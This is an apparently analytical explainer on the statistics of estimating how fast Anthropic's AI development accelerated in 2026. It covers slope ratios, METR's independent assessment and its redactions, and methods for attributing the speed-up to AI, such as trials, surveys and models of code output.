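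A difference has no denominator, so its interval stays finite even when the baseline is close to zero. In the original example, growth rose by 14 points a year, with a 95% interval of 5.6 to 22.4. If the baseline's standard error is 8, the interval widens to −3.5 to 31.5, which includes no change.

Zhu's price index is a real example of the problem. A simple index that follows each AI model's own price over time leaves out much of the improvement for buyers, because better models often launch at about the same price as the ones they surpass. Zhu therefore also calculated a price at constant capability, using a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores.

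From January 2025 to July 2026, this adjusted price per token (a token is a short piece of text) fell by 0.51 a year on a natural-log scale, or about 40%. The simple index fell by 0.07 a year, or about 7%. The adjusted price therefore fell about seven times as fast, but this ratio is sensitive to small changes in the simple index's rate because that rate is close to zero. If the simple index had fallen by 0.05 a year, the ratio would have been about 10, while the difference between the two rates would have grown by only 0.02. Zhu estimates that difference at 0.43 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.82.

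A difference is also better than a ratio when the sign of one of the rates is uncertain. The first version of Zhu's paper compared the price per token with the price per completed task, which also depends on how many tokens a model uses. Reasoning models use many more tokens, so the price per task can rise while the price per token falls.

Zhu estimated the trends with regressions on a rolling window of months. With a seven-month window, the price per token fell by 0.51 a year and the price per task rose by 0.47, but the interval for the per-task trend ran from −0.45 to 1.39. With a 13-month window, the per-task price fell. The ratio of the two seven-month trends would be −0.9, which has no useful meaning because the per-token price definitely fell but the per-task price may have risen or fallen. The gap between those two trends was 0.98, with an interval of 0.02 to 1.95, and the first version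 treated only this gap as established.

The revised version withdraws that finding. The per-task trend still changes direction, from a rise of 0.79 a year with the seven-month window to a fall of 0.48 with the 13-month one, but all the revised intervals for per-task rates and gaps include zero. The main reason is that the data source measured each model's token use only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply that figure to earlier months. Using a difference avoided the unstable ratio but did not make up for the missing measurements.

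Zhu also found that the result depends on the spacing of the capability scale. Leaving out six suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, and the old and new scores had a correlation of 0.998. But it slowed the estimated yearly fall in the adjusted per-token price by 0.40 or 0.51 under two ways of handling errors in the capability scores. Under the method chosen in advance, the change was only 0.17, with an interval of −0.32 to 0.67. Ratios and differences of growth rates both depend on this spacing, so either can change even when the ranking of models is stable.

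A difference, unlike a ratio, depends on the units of the measure, so doubling every ECI score would double it. For the same reason, a rise of 7 index points a year cannot be compared directly with a rise of one doubling a year in time horizons. A sensible report gives both slopes with their standard errors and covariance, so that readers can calculate either quantity. The ratio can be the headline when the baseline slope is clearly above zero, say by at least four standard errors. Otherwise the difference is safer. The attributable share needs the same caution because it is also a ratio and becomes unstable when the total speed-up is small.

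### Above 1 and above 2 are separate claims

If the baseline is positive, a slope ratio above 1 means that b₂ − b₁ is above zero, and a ratio above 2 means that b₂ − 2b₁ is above zero. For any threshold k, the test statistic is

z = (b₂ − k·b₁) / √(s₂² − 2k·s₁₂ + k²s₁²).

In the original example, with s₁₂ equal to zero, z is 14/4.27 = 3.3 for a threshold of 1 and −1/5 = −0.2 for a threshold of 2. The table gives one-sided p-values, and a value below 0.05 establishes the claim at the 5% level.

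| Threshold | p-value for the claim that the ratio is above it | p-value for the claim that the ratio is below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.9995 |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The data establish that the growth rate rose and that it did not triple, but not whether it doubled. Concluding from the estimated ratio of 1.93 that it has not doubled ignores the estimate's error. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic leaves the same question open, since it excludes 1 but includes 2.

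Showing that the ratio exceeds 2 also takes much more precise data than showing that it exceeds 1. If the true ratio were 2.5, with a baseline of 15 and the same standard errors, the analyst would have only a 44% chance of establishing a ratio above 2. The true ratio would have to be about 2.8 for that chance to reach 80%.

Whether a safety rule applies can therefore depend on who has to prove what. In the example, a rule that applies only once a developer has established a ratio above 2 would not apply, but a rule that applies until the developer has established a ratio below 2 would. Both rules use the same data, so the choice between them depends on how the harm from acting too early compares with the harm from acting too late.

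A Bayesian analysis can give the probability that the ratio is above 2, which is often more useful for such a decision. In the example, this probability is 42% with flat priors on the slopes and 15% with the sceptical prior. The difference shows how much the conclusion still depends on prior beliefs.

Anthropic's policy requires growth to be at least twice as fast as two different baselines. Claiming that both ratios exceed 2 requires both tests to succeed, so testing each at the 5% level keeps the overall error rate at or below 5%. However, one baseline is the fastest earlier rate, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high, so the ratio to that baseline will tend to be too low.

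## The estimates of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic published its first slope ratio in April 2026, and METR published an outside estimate in November. Estimates from those months range from about 1.5 to 4.3. Much of that spread comes from the choice of breakpoint and models, not from changes in Anthropic's pace.

### The first slope ratio

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its two-line fit with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.

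One model well above the trend is enough to produce this range. Suppose every earlier model lies exactly on the old trend, and the later line runs straight from the breakpoint to the new model. If the new model is L months ahead of the trend and came out m months after the breakpoint, then

slope ratio = 1 + L/m.

Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend. A breakpoint at Opus 4.5, released roughly four and a half months earlier, gives a ratio of 2.1, and one at Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, gives 3.6. Anthropic's own values differ because real models scatter around the trend, but a breakpoint closer to the high score still tends to give a higher ratio. The five-month lead was therefore a better summary in April than any of the three ratios.

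Anthropic also tested the result by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, then refitting the lines. It re-estimated the whole index at each earlier release date, using only the data available at the time. If every new model had looked like a break in the trend on its release, the method would have been flawed. Anthropic describes the slope ratio as relatively stable but concedes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method, so the upward bend appears more robust than any particular estimate of its size.

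The error bars on the scores may also be too narrow. Anthropic re-estimated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these samples share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with two newly collected sets. For a simple average, this makes the error bars about half as wide as they should be, unless the analyst rescales them. The error bars for Mythos Preview were still large, because most of the benchmarks were below its level and few could measure it precisely.

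Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers and said it did not know whether later models would continue the steeper trend. A few such advances could easily have produced a one-off jump.

### How the estimate changed after April

Neither Opus 4.7 nor Claude Opus 4.8 could change the slope ratio, because neither set a record. Anthropic reported in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Until a stronger model arrived, the case for acceleration depended on a single score.

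By the autumn, Anthropic had stronger models to include in its estimates. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a speed-up of at least 1.5, and the one for Claude Haiku 5.5 gives a ratio of about 1.7. He doesn't say whether the first figure is a slope ratio on the AECI, so it may not be comparable with the others.

| Document | Estimate |
|---|---|
| System card for Mythos Preview, April | 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint |
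| System cards for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, spring | No effect on the ratio, because neither model set a record |
| System card for Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Haiku 5.5, autumn | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |

The ratio can fall from 4.3 to 1.7 without progress slowing down. If Anthropic had kept the same five-month lead over the old trend, the ratio given by the formula above would fall every month after the breakpoint, to about 1.9 at six months and 1.4 at a year. A ratio of 1.7 or more a year after the breakpoint therefore means that the lead has grown.

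### METR's assessment

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

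According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the data METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal forecasts. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR put the breakpoint at October 2025 and estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had since grown 1.9 times as fast as before. METR's staff did their own analysis and could study data that outsiders cannot see, but they still used Anthropic's index and test results. If the company's choice of benchmarks exaggerates recent gains, METR's ratio will too.

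At 1.9 times the old growth rate, 12 months brought as much progress as 22.8 months did before. Anthropic would then be about 11 months ahead of its old trend, or between 6 and 22 months at the ends of the confidence interval. METR, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, likewise said that Anthropic's benchmark progress over the past year matched its progress from October 2023 to October 2025.

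### Why METR's judgement is wider than its interval

Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The two estimates measure slightly different things. The 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the judgement concerns the pace in October 2026. If growth kept speeding up during the year, the pace at the end was higher than the average. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German repost of the first part of METR's report, lists this possibility among the reasons METR's estimate could be too low. METR had evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further.

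The judged range also allows for errors that the confidence interval leaves out. METR's other analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of analysis can matter more than the sampling error within one analysis. The highest of those ratios is 2.6 times the lowest, compared with 1.9 times for the confidence interval and 2.3 times for the judged range.

METR gave no probability for the range of 1.3 to 3, so there is no basis for treating it as another 95% interval. If it were one, the error it adds to the statistical interval would have a standard deviation of about 15%, which looks small given that Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks the index's greatest source of uncertainty.

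According to uncutnews, which reproduces the argument, METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in compute. This expectation makes its conclusion more notable. Team members still disagreed after seeing the evidence, but most came to favour a figure of about two.

The sceptical prior from the earlier worked example would lower METR's 1.9 to about 1.7. METR still settled on about two, which suggests that its other evidence supported a figure at least that high. Outsiders cannot check this because the public report omits most of that evidence.

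### Which models enter the fit

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's ratio is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. The data also include an unreleased model from 2022.

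Including these models is fair only if the baseline period also includes the best internal models from that time, especially those from around the breakpoint, where the score affects both slopes.

Suppose the baseline rate is 15.5 points a year for the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, and the rate in the following year is 29.5, or 1.9 times as high. If Anthropic's best internal model at the October 2025 breakpoint was two points stronger than the series shows, the baseline rate rises to 16.8, the later rate falls to 27.5, and the ratio drops to 1.6.

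The estimate changes most when other companies' models are added. With all developers in the fit, METR gets a ratio of only 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

If Anthropic's scores were too low near the end of the baseline period, the 1.9 is too high, as in the example above. If other companies tuned their models more closely to the tests, their scores could exaggerate how fast the frontier was moving before October 2025. In that case the 1.4 is too low, and the Anthropic-only series is the better guide to the company's research.

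Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. With a baseline of 15.5 points a year, growth at 1.9 times that rate adds nearly eight more points in a year than growth at 1.4 times, or about six months of progress at the old rate. If Anthropic gained that much on the frontier, the ratios of 1.9 for the company and 1.4 for the industry could both be correct. Part of Anthropic's acceleration would then be temporary, because the extra growth from catching up would end once it had caught up.

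### A slow baseline and easy-to-check tasks

METR also warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal growth would have been 20% faster, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6. A baseline 46% faster would reduce it to 1.3.

Growth on Epoch AI's public index had sped up in 2024, so the industry as a whole was not slow during most of this period. Any unusual slowness was therefore specific to Anthropic. This is consistent with both the lower ratio for all developers and the possibility that Anthropic was catching up.

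The baseline varies between Anthropic's own documents. It was 15.5 points a year in the April fit, but 13.6 in the later eight-model line quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. Dividing the later slope of 28.8 by these baselines gives 1.9 and 2.1. The second ratio is only a rough check because it compares slopes from two different fits, but a baseline difference this small can move a result across a threshold of 2.

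The AECI also consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate how much faster models are improving at work that calls for judgement. Infobae lists this among METR's reservations. But according to uncutnews, METR also saw signs that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. The sources do not show which effect is larger. The ratio therefore applies to well-specified tasks and may not hold for all of Anthropic's research.

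Another problem is the growing shortage of tests that are difficult enough for Anthropic's strongest models. Most of the benchmarks were already too easy for Mythos Preview in April, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR found them increasingly saturated by the autumn. The newest scores are therefore the least precise, even though they largely determine the later slope.

### Comparison with the public index

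If the pace of AI progress had doubled across the industry in October 2025, Epoch AI's public index should show it. The speed-up that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models came about a year earlier, so it can't be the same change.

The estimate of any newer change depends on the split date. The ratio is 1.0 with a split at GPT-5 and 1.4 with a split at GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the breakpoint METR uses. The second ratio matches METR's for all developers, but this could be luck, since the match disappears when the split moves by two months.

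The public index leaves out companies' internal models. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, argues that the acceleration is visible only when they are included.

If Anthropic's internal models are as far ahead as METR's ratio implies, the public index should start rising faster when the company releases them or models of similar strength. If it does not, it is more likely that the AECI exaggerates the gains or that the public benchmarks can no longer measure them. A faster rise would still not show whether other companies had sped up, because one company's models can set all the records.

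### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted information. METR stated that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

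Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The AECI ratio and its interval are public, so readers can at least compare them with Anthropic's published scores. They cannot check METR's broader judgement this way, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on it more than would be ideal.

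METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Such pressure would usually favour a company's preferred account, but the main result shows no obvious sign of it, since METR reported more acceleration than Anthropic had publicly acknowledged.

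METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible.

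METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The August figures measure how much AI sped up research, not the slope ratio. Even so, the public wording was true of the central estimate but did not show how close it was to the policy's threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help other developers go faster, increasing the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable for specific research methods but weaker for summary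 figures, such as the growth rate of each intermediate measure, which would show how fast Anthropic is moving without necessarily revealing what drives the speed-up.

McCandlish also promised that a report in the following weeks would give Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stood against its policy. Outsiders cannot recalculate the slope ratio from the stock-market filing that followed five days later, so the filing does not replace this analysis.

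### A step change or a self-reinforcing rise

People who accept the estimate of 1.9 can still disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, Anthropic's growth rate has settled at a higher level, or the rise is self-reinforcing and will keep getting faster.

The table compares these possibilities by the lead over the old trend, in months, that each would produce from a starting point of October 2025.

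| Pattern of growth | April 2026 | October 2026 | October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in April, then the old rate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.9 times the old rate for a year, then the old rate | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| 1.9 times the old rate throughout | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| A rate that climbs evenly and averages 1.9 times the old one in the first year | 3 | 11 | 43 |

The main evidence against a single jump is that the lead seems to have grown from about five months in April to about 11 in October. If so, Anthropic made nearly a year of ordinary progress in six months, even after the gain from Mythos Preview. thezvi goes further and argues that the unreleased models rule out a single jump.

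The published numbers favour continued fast growth after April but do not exclude a single jump. At a ratio of 1.5, the lower end of METR's interval, the lead in October is only six months, barely more than in April. A five-month jump halfway through the year, with no other change, would also produce a slope ratio between 1.4 and 1.6, depending on how the analyst fits the later line.

The case for a self-reinforcing rise is weaker still. The last three rows all use METR's average of 1.9, so they must match in October 2026 and can be distinguished only in April. Mythos Preview's lead of about five months fits a constant higher rate better than a steadily climbing one, which would have given a lead of about three. But the difference is less than three index points, and the error bars on that model's score were large. A growth rate that was still climbing could also have reached 2.8 times the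 old rate by October, which is close to the upper figure that METR would not find surprising.

METR's argument for further acceleration depends mainly on having seen no significant evidence that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Combined with signs that AI already explains most of the current speed-up, this suggests that AI could keep accelerating its own development. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it said it was not confident in its assessment. Anthropic also redacted the details, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this part of the argument is.

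By October 2027, the possible leads range from 5 to 43 months. Even an imprecise index should distinguish some of these patterns if Anthropic has benchmarks hard enough to measure its strongest models.

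## Estimating how much of a speed-up is due to AI

A slope ratio does not show why growth sped up. To attribute part of the speed-up to AI, an analyst has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

Let b₁ be the growth rate in the baseline period, b₂ the later growth rate, and b₀ the rate that the later period would have had without AI. The attributable share is

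(b₂ − b₀) / (b₂ − b₁).

In an invented example, an index grew by 15 points a year and then by 30. If other changes alone would have raised growth to 18, AI accounts for 12 of the 15 extra points, or 80%. Unlike the two observed growth rates, the 18 can't be measured from the trend and has to be estimated from other evidence.

The analyst also has to define "without AI". Anthropic's engineers were already using Claude to write and run code before October 2025, when METR's baseline ends, so removing all AI would also remove help that the baseline includes. If that earlier help added one point a year to growth, removing all AI would leave growth at 17 points a year, and the share due to AI would rise to 87%. Holding AI use at its baseline level makes more sense for explaining a change since the baseline.

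The share of the speed-up due to AI can't be interpreted reliably when the total speed-up is close to zero. In the table, the baseline is 15 points a year, and AI adds two points a year in every case.

| Growth with AI | Growth without AI | Slope ratio | Attributable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 1.67 | 20% |
| 17 | 15 | 1.13 | 100% |
| 16 | 14 | 1.07 | 200% |
| 15 | 13 | 1.00 | Undefined |
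| 14 | 12 | 0.93 | −200% |

The share can exceed 100%, which means that growth would have slowed down without AI. But when the slope ratio is near 1, a change of one point in the measured growth rate can move the share from 100% to 200%, so the analyst should report AI's contribution in points a year instead.

### From METR's 80% to a factor for AI alone

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guesses that AI causes most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the public cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the full version.

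Converting the 80% into a factor for AI alone requires assuming how the causes of the speed-up combine. If R is the slope ratio and s is AI's share, AI's factor is 1 + s(R − 1) when the causes add and Rˢ when they multiply.

| Slope ratio | AI alone, if causes add | AI alone, if causes multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 2.28 |

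Multiplying is more natural when causes reinforce each other, as better coding tools and more chips for experiments probably do, but the two versions differ little here. In both, AI's own factor is below 2 when the total is 2. If AI's share is 80%, the total would have to reach 2.25 with adding, or 2.38 with multiplying, for AI's own factor to be 2.

The uncertainty is much larger than the difference between the two formulas. If the true share is between 40% and 100%, and the slope ratio is within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, AI's own factor is between about 1.2 and 2.8. These are outer bounds, since they combine the two lowest values and the two highest. If every share in that range is equally likely, and METR's interval describes the probability of each slope ratio, the total speed-up has about a 40% chance of exceeding 2, while AI's own factor has a 10–14% chance.

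The dates also don't match, because the 80% refers to the acceleration in October 2026, whereas 1.9 is an average over the previous year. METR thinks that other causes probably contributed in late 2025, and The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution has grown since. AI's average share over the year was therefore probably below 80%. If it was 60%, AI's factor would be 1.47 instead of 1.67.

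The pace of progress can therefore double without AI alone having doubled it. The threshold in Anthropic's policy requires only a doubled pace and a plausible case that automated research is substantially responsible. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had crossed it by 15 July, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

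### Ruling out other causes

One way to estimate AI's share of a speed-up is to rule out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This removes an important alternative explanation, since Todd had suggested in May that Mythos Preview might be strong because of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

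Attributing a speed-up to AI by ruling out other causes works only if the list of other causes is complete. Staff numbers, better data, human ideas and the compute researchers use for experiments could also have contributed.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concentrates on experiments. Researchers with AI help can devise and code more experiments, which makes the compute for running them more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to expand it. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

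software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI multiplies research labour by K and the company responds by multiplying research compute by K, progress also rises by a factor of K. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the gain comes from labour and 45% from compute. Splitting METR's 80% in those proportions attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half.

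Whether 44% or 80% is right depends on what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic expanded its research compute only because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, the full 80% is due to AI. If the company would have bought the chips anyway, the extra compute is a separate cause. The lower figure is what AI would have achieved with research compute held fixed, so it is the relevant one for Tadepalli's argument that regulators should consider limits on research compute.

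His calculation also assumes that research compute grew in proportion to AI's help. Expanding compute this way makes sense for a company if extra chips cost no more than the previous ones, but it makes less sense if each additional chip has to be taken from training or from serving paying customers. Anthropic's figures for research compute would largely settle whether it grew in that proportion.

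### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids the need to list other causes, because AI access is assigned at random. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes one that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed 246 tasks, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

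Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that developers from the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04.

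METR regards the new results as unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more to decline. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR assigned to be done without AI.

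This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose ten tasks take an hour each by hand, and AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to 15 minutes each. AI then reduces the total from ten hours to seven. If the developer withholds those four tasks, the trial shows no effect.

The time spent on a task is also harder to record now, because developers work on something else while an agent runs. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers.

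Even a perfect version of either trial would provide little evidence about Anthropic in October 2026. The trials used much older models, studied developers working on open-source projects, and measured how long tasks on the developers' existing lists took rather than how fast a company's research progressed.

### What staff report

Surveys are easier to run and can cover the newest internal models, but they rely on people knowing how productive they would have been without AI. The first METR trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

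In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR found that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also treated one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence.

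The next figures, by contrast, rose. The Mythos Preview system card cited a roughly fourfold uplift from a staff survey. By October 2026, users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

According to Infobae, METR considers the latest answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. The doubling might be more informative than the level, because any constant exaggeration would cancel out. But the exaggeration may not be constant, since people may now use AI for more work they would never have done by hand.

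In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the estimated gain from AI depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. For example, someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time that one used to take has worked ten times as fast, but if only two of the charts are useful, the gain in value is much smaller.

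### The argument from merged code

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa nevertheless derives an estimate of researcher uplift from it in a note for METR (2026). His simplest model treats research as the product of two inputs:

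research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

The exponents reflect an assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If code output rises eightfold and AI doesn't help with the other work, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

A natural objection is that extra code may be nearly useless without extra thinking. Kwa therefore tries a more general model with a parameter σ, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If g is the speed-up per hour of coding, β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, U is the researcher's overall uplift and M is the increase in code, then

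U = [β·g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

Solving these equations with M = 8 and β = 0.5 gives almost the same uplift for very different values of σ.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 (the simple model) | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code cannot easily replace thinking, researchers shift their time from coding to thinking, so an eightfold rise in code implies a very large speed-up per hour of coding. If it can, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the same rise.

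The estimate is much more sensitive to the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. In METR's first trial, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI (interval 1.2 to 2.6). If the extra lines added nothing, and Anthropic's code is inflated to the same degree, real output rose only 4.4 times and the uplift falls to 2.1. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that around half of it might have very little value. He put the increase in real code closer to 2.5 times, which gives an uplift of 1.6.

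Kwa replies that padding cannot explain most of the rise. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level over the next two quarters. This is a good answer to the claim that AI writes wordy code, but not to the claim that people now write code of little value. The model assumes that researchers divide their time to maximise research. They may instead code more because coding has become more enjoyable, or write product features that bring in customers without improving the next AI model.

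Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he thinks it is probably above 2. Others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, his figure applies to a researcher's work, not to the pace of AI progress.

### Ratings of how much work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a measure of the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Claude "leads" work when it does the work under human supervision. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

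The 26% of work that Claude leads is not the share of the speed-up due to AI. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, and METR's interviewees said this assistance was the main source of the speed-up. It could also be smaller if Claude leads many tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

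Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings, so it matters how well those ratings agree with human ones. Raw agreement can overstate how well raters match. Two raters who each picked 26% of tasks at random would still agree on 62% of all tasks, because most would be in neither selection. A useful check would be to have people and models rate the same tasks, drawn from both February and August. Otherwise, a change in how the raters judge could be mistaken for a change in the work.

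### From a task to a company

A person can finish a task 12 times as fast without the company making progress 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor of s and leaves the rest unchanged. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − p + p/s).

If half the work is unaffected, making the other half three times as fast makes the whole 1.5 times as fast. Making it 12 times as fast raises the overall factor to 1.85, and even an infinite speed-up gives only 2. Anthropic notes in a study of productivity gains that the tasks AI helps with least may become bottlenecks.

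The limit of 2 applies when the mix of work stays the same. People can exceed it by replacing some careful planning with extra experiments, which is why Kwa's model gives a speed-up of 2.8 even though AI doesn't help with half of the original work.

"Uplift" can also refer to different quantities. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research) distinguishes four.

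| Quantity | Definition |
|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times larger the staff would have to be, without AI |
| Current-work acceleration | How many times longer last week's work would have taken without AI |
| Fraction of work done by AI | For example, the percentage of lines of code that AI writes |

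A team that works four times as fast usually achieves more than a team with four times as many people, because the larger team has more coordinating to do. Of the first three measures, current-work acceleration gives the largest estimate of the speed-up, because it includes work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

Greenblatt then converts serial labour acceleration into overall progress, using the same formula for labour and compute that Tadepalli adopted. With research compute fixed, accelerating labour by a factor of four makes research 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which AI does not speed up in this model. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

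Doubling overall progress requires accelerating labour by a factor of about 5.3. That factor falls to 3.7 if the exponent on labour is 0.7 and rises to 21 if it is 0.3, and Greenblatt considers both exponents somewhat plausible. In April, he guessed that Anthropic's labour acceleration was about 1.55, well below the survey's figure of four.

Cotra follows similar steps but accounts for diminishing returns. When research speeds up, the company uses up the easier ideas sooner, so it needs more and more labour to keep the same pace. She starts from a range of 4 to 9 and arrives at about 10 for October 2026, which is close to the 12 that staff reported.

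This agreement is weaker than it looks. With Greenblatt's constants and no diminishing returns, a 12-fold labour acceleration would make overall progress about three times as fast, well above METR's central estimate. A modeller can reconcile the two figures by adding diminishing returns or by assuming that staff exaggerate. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused progress to double, so it is not evidence that AI did so.

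### What would identify the share better

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". More detailed records would help measure the speed-up, but an experiment inside the company would help more.

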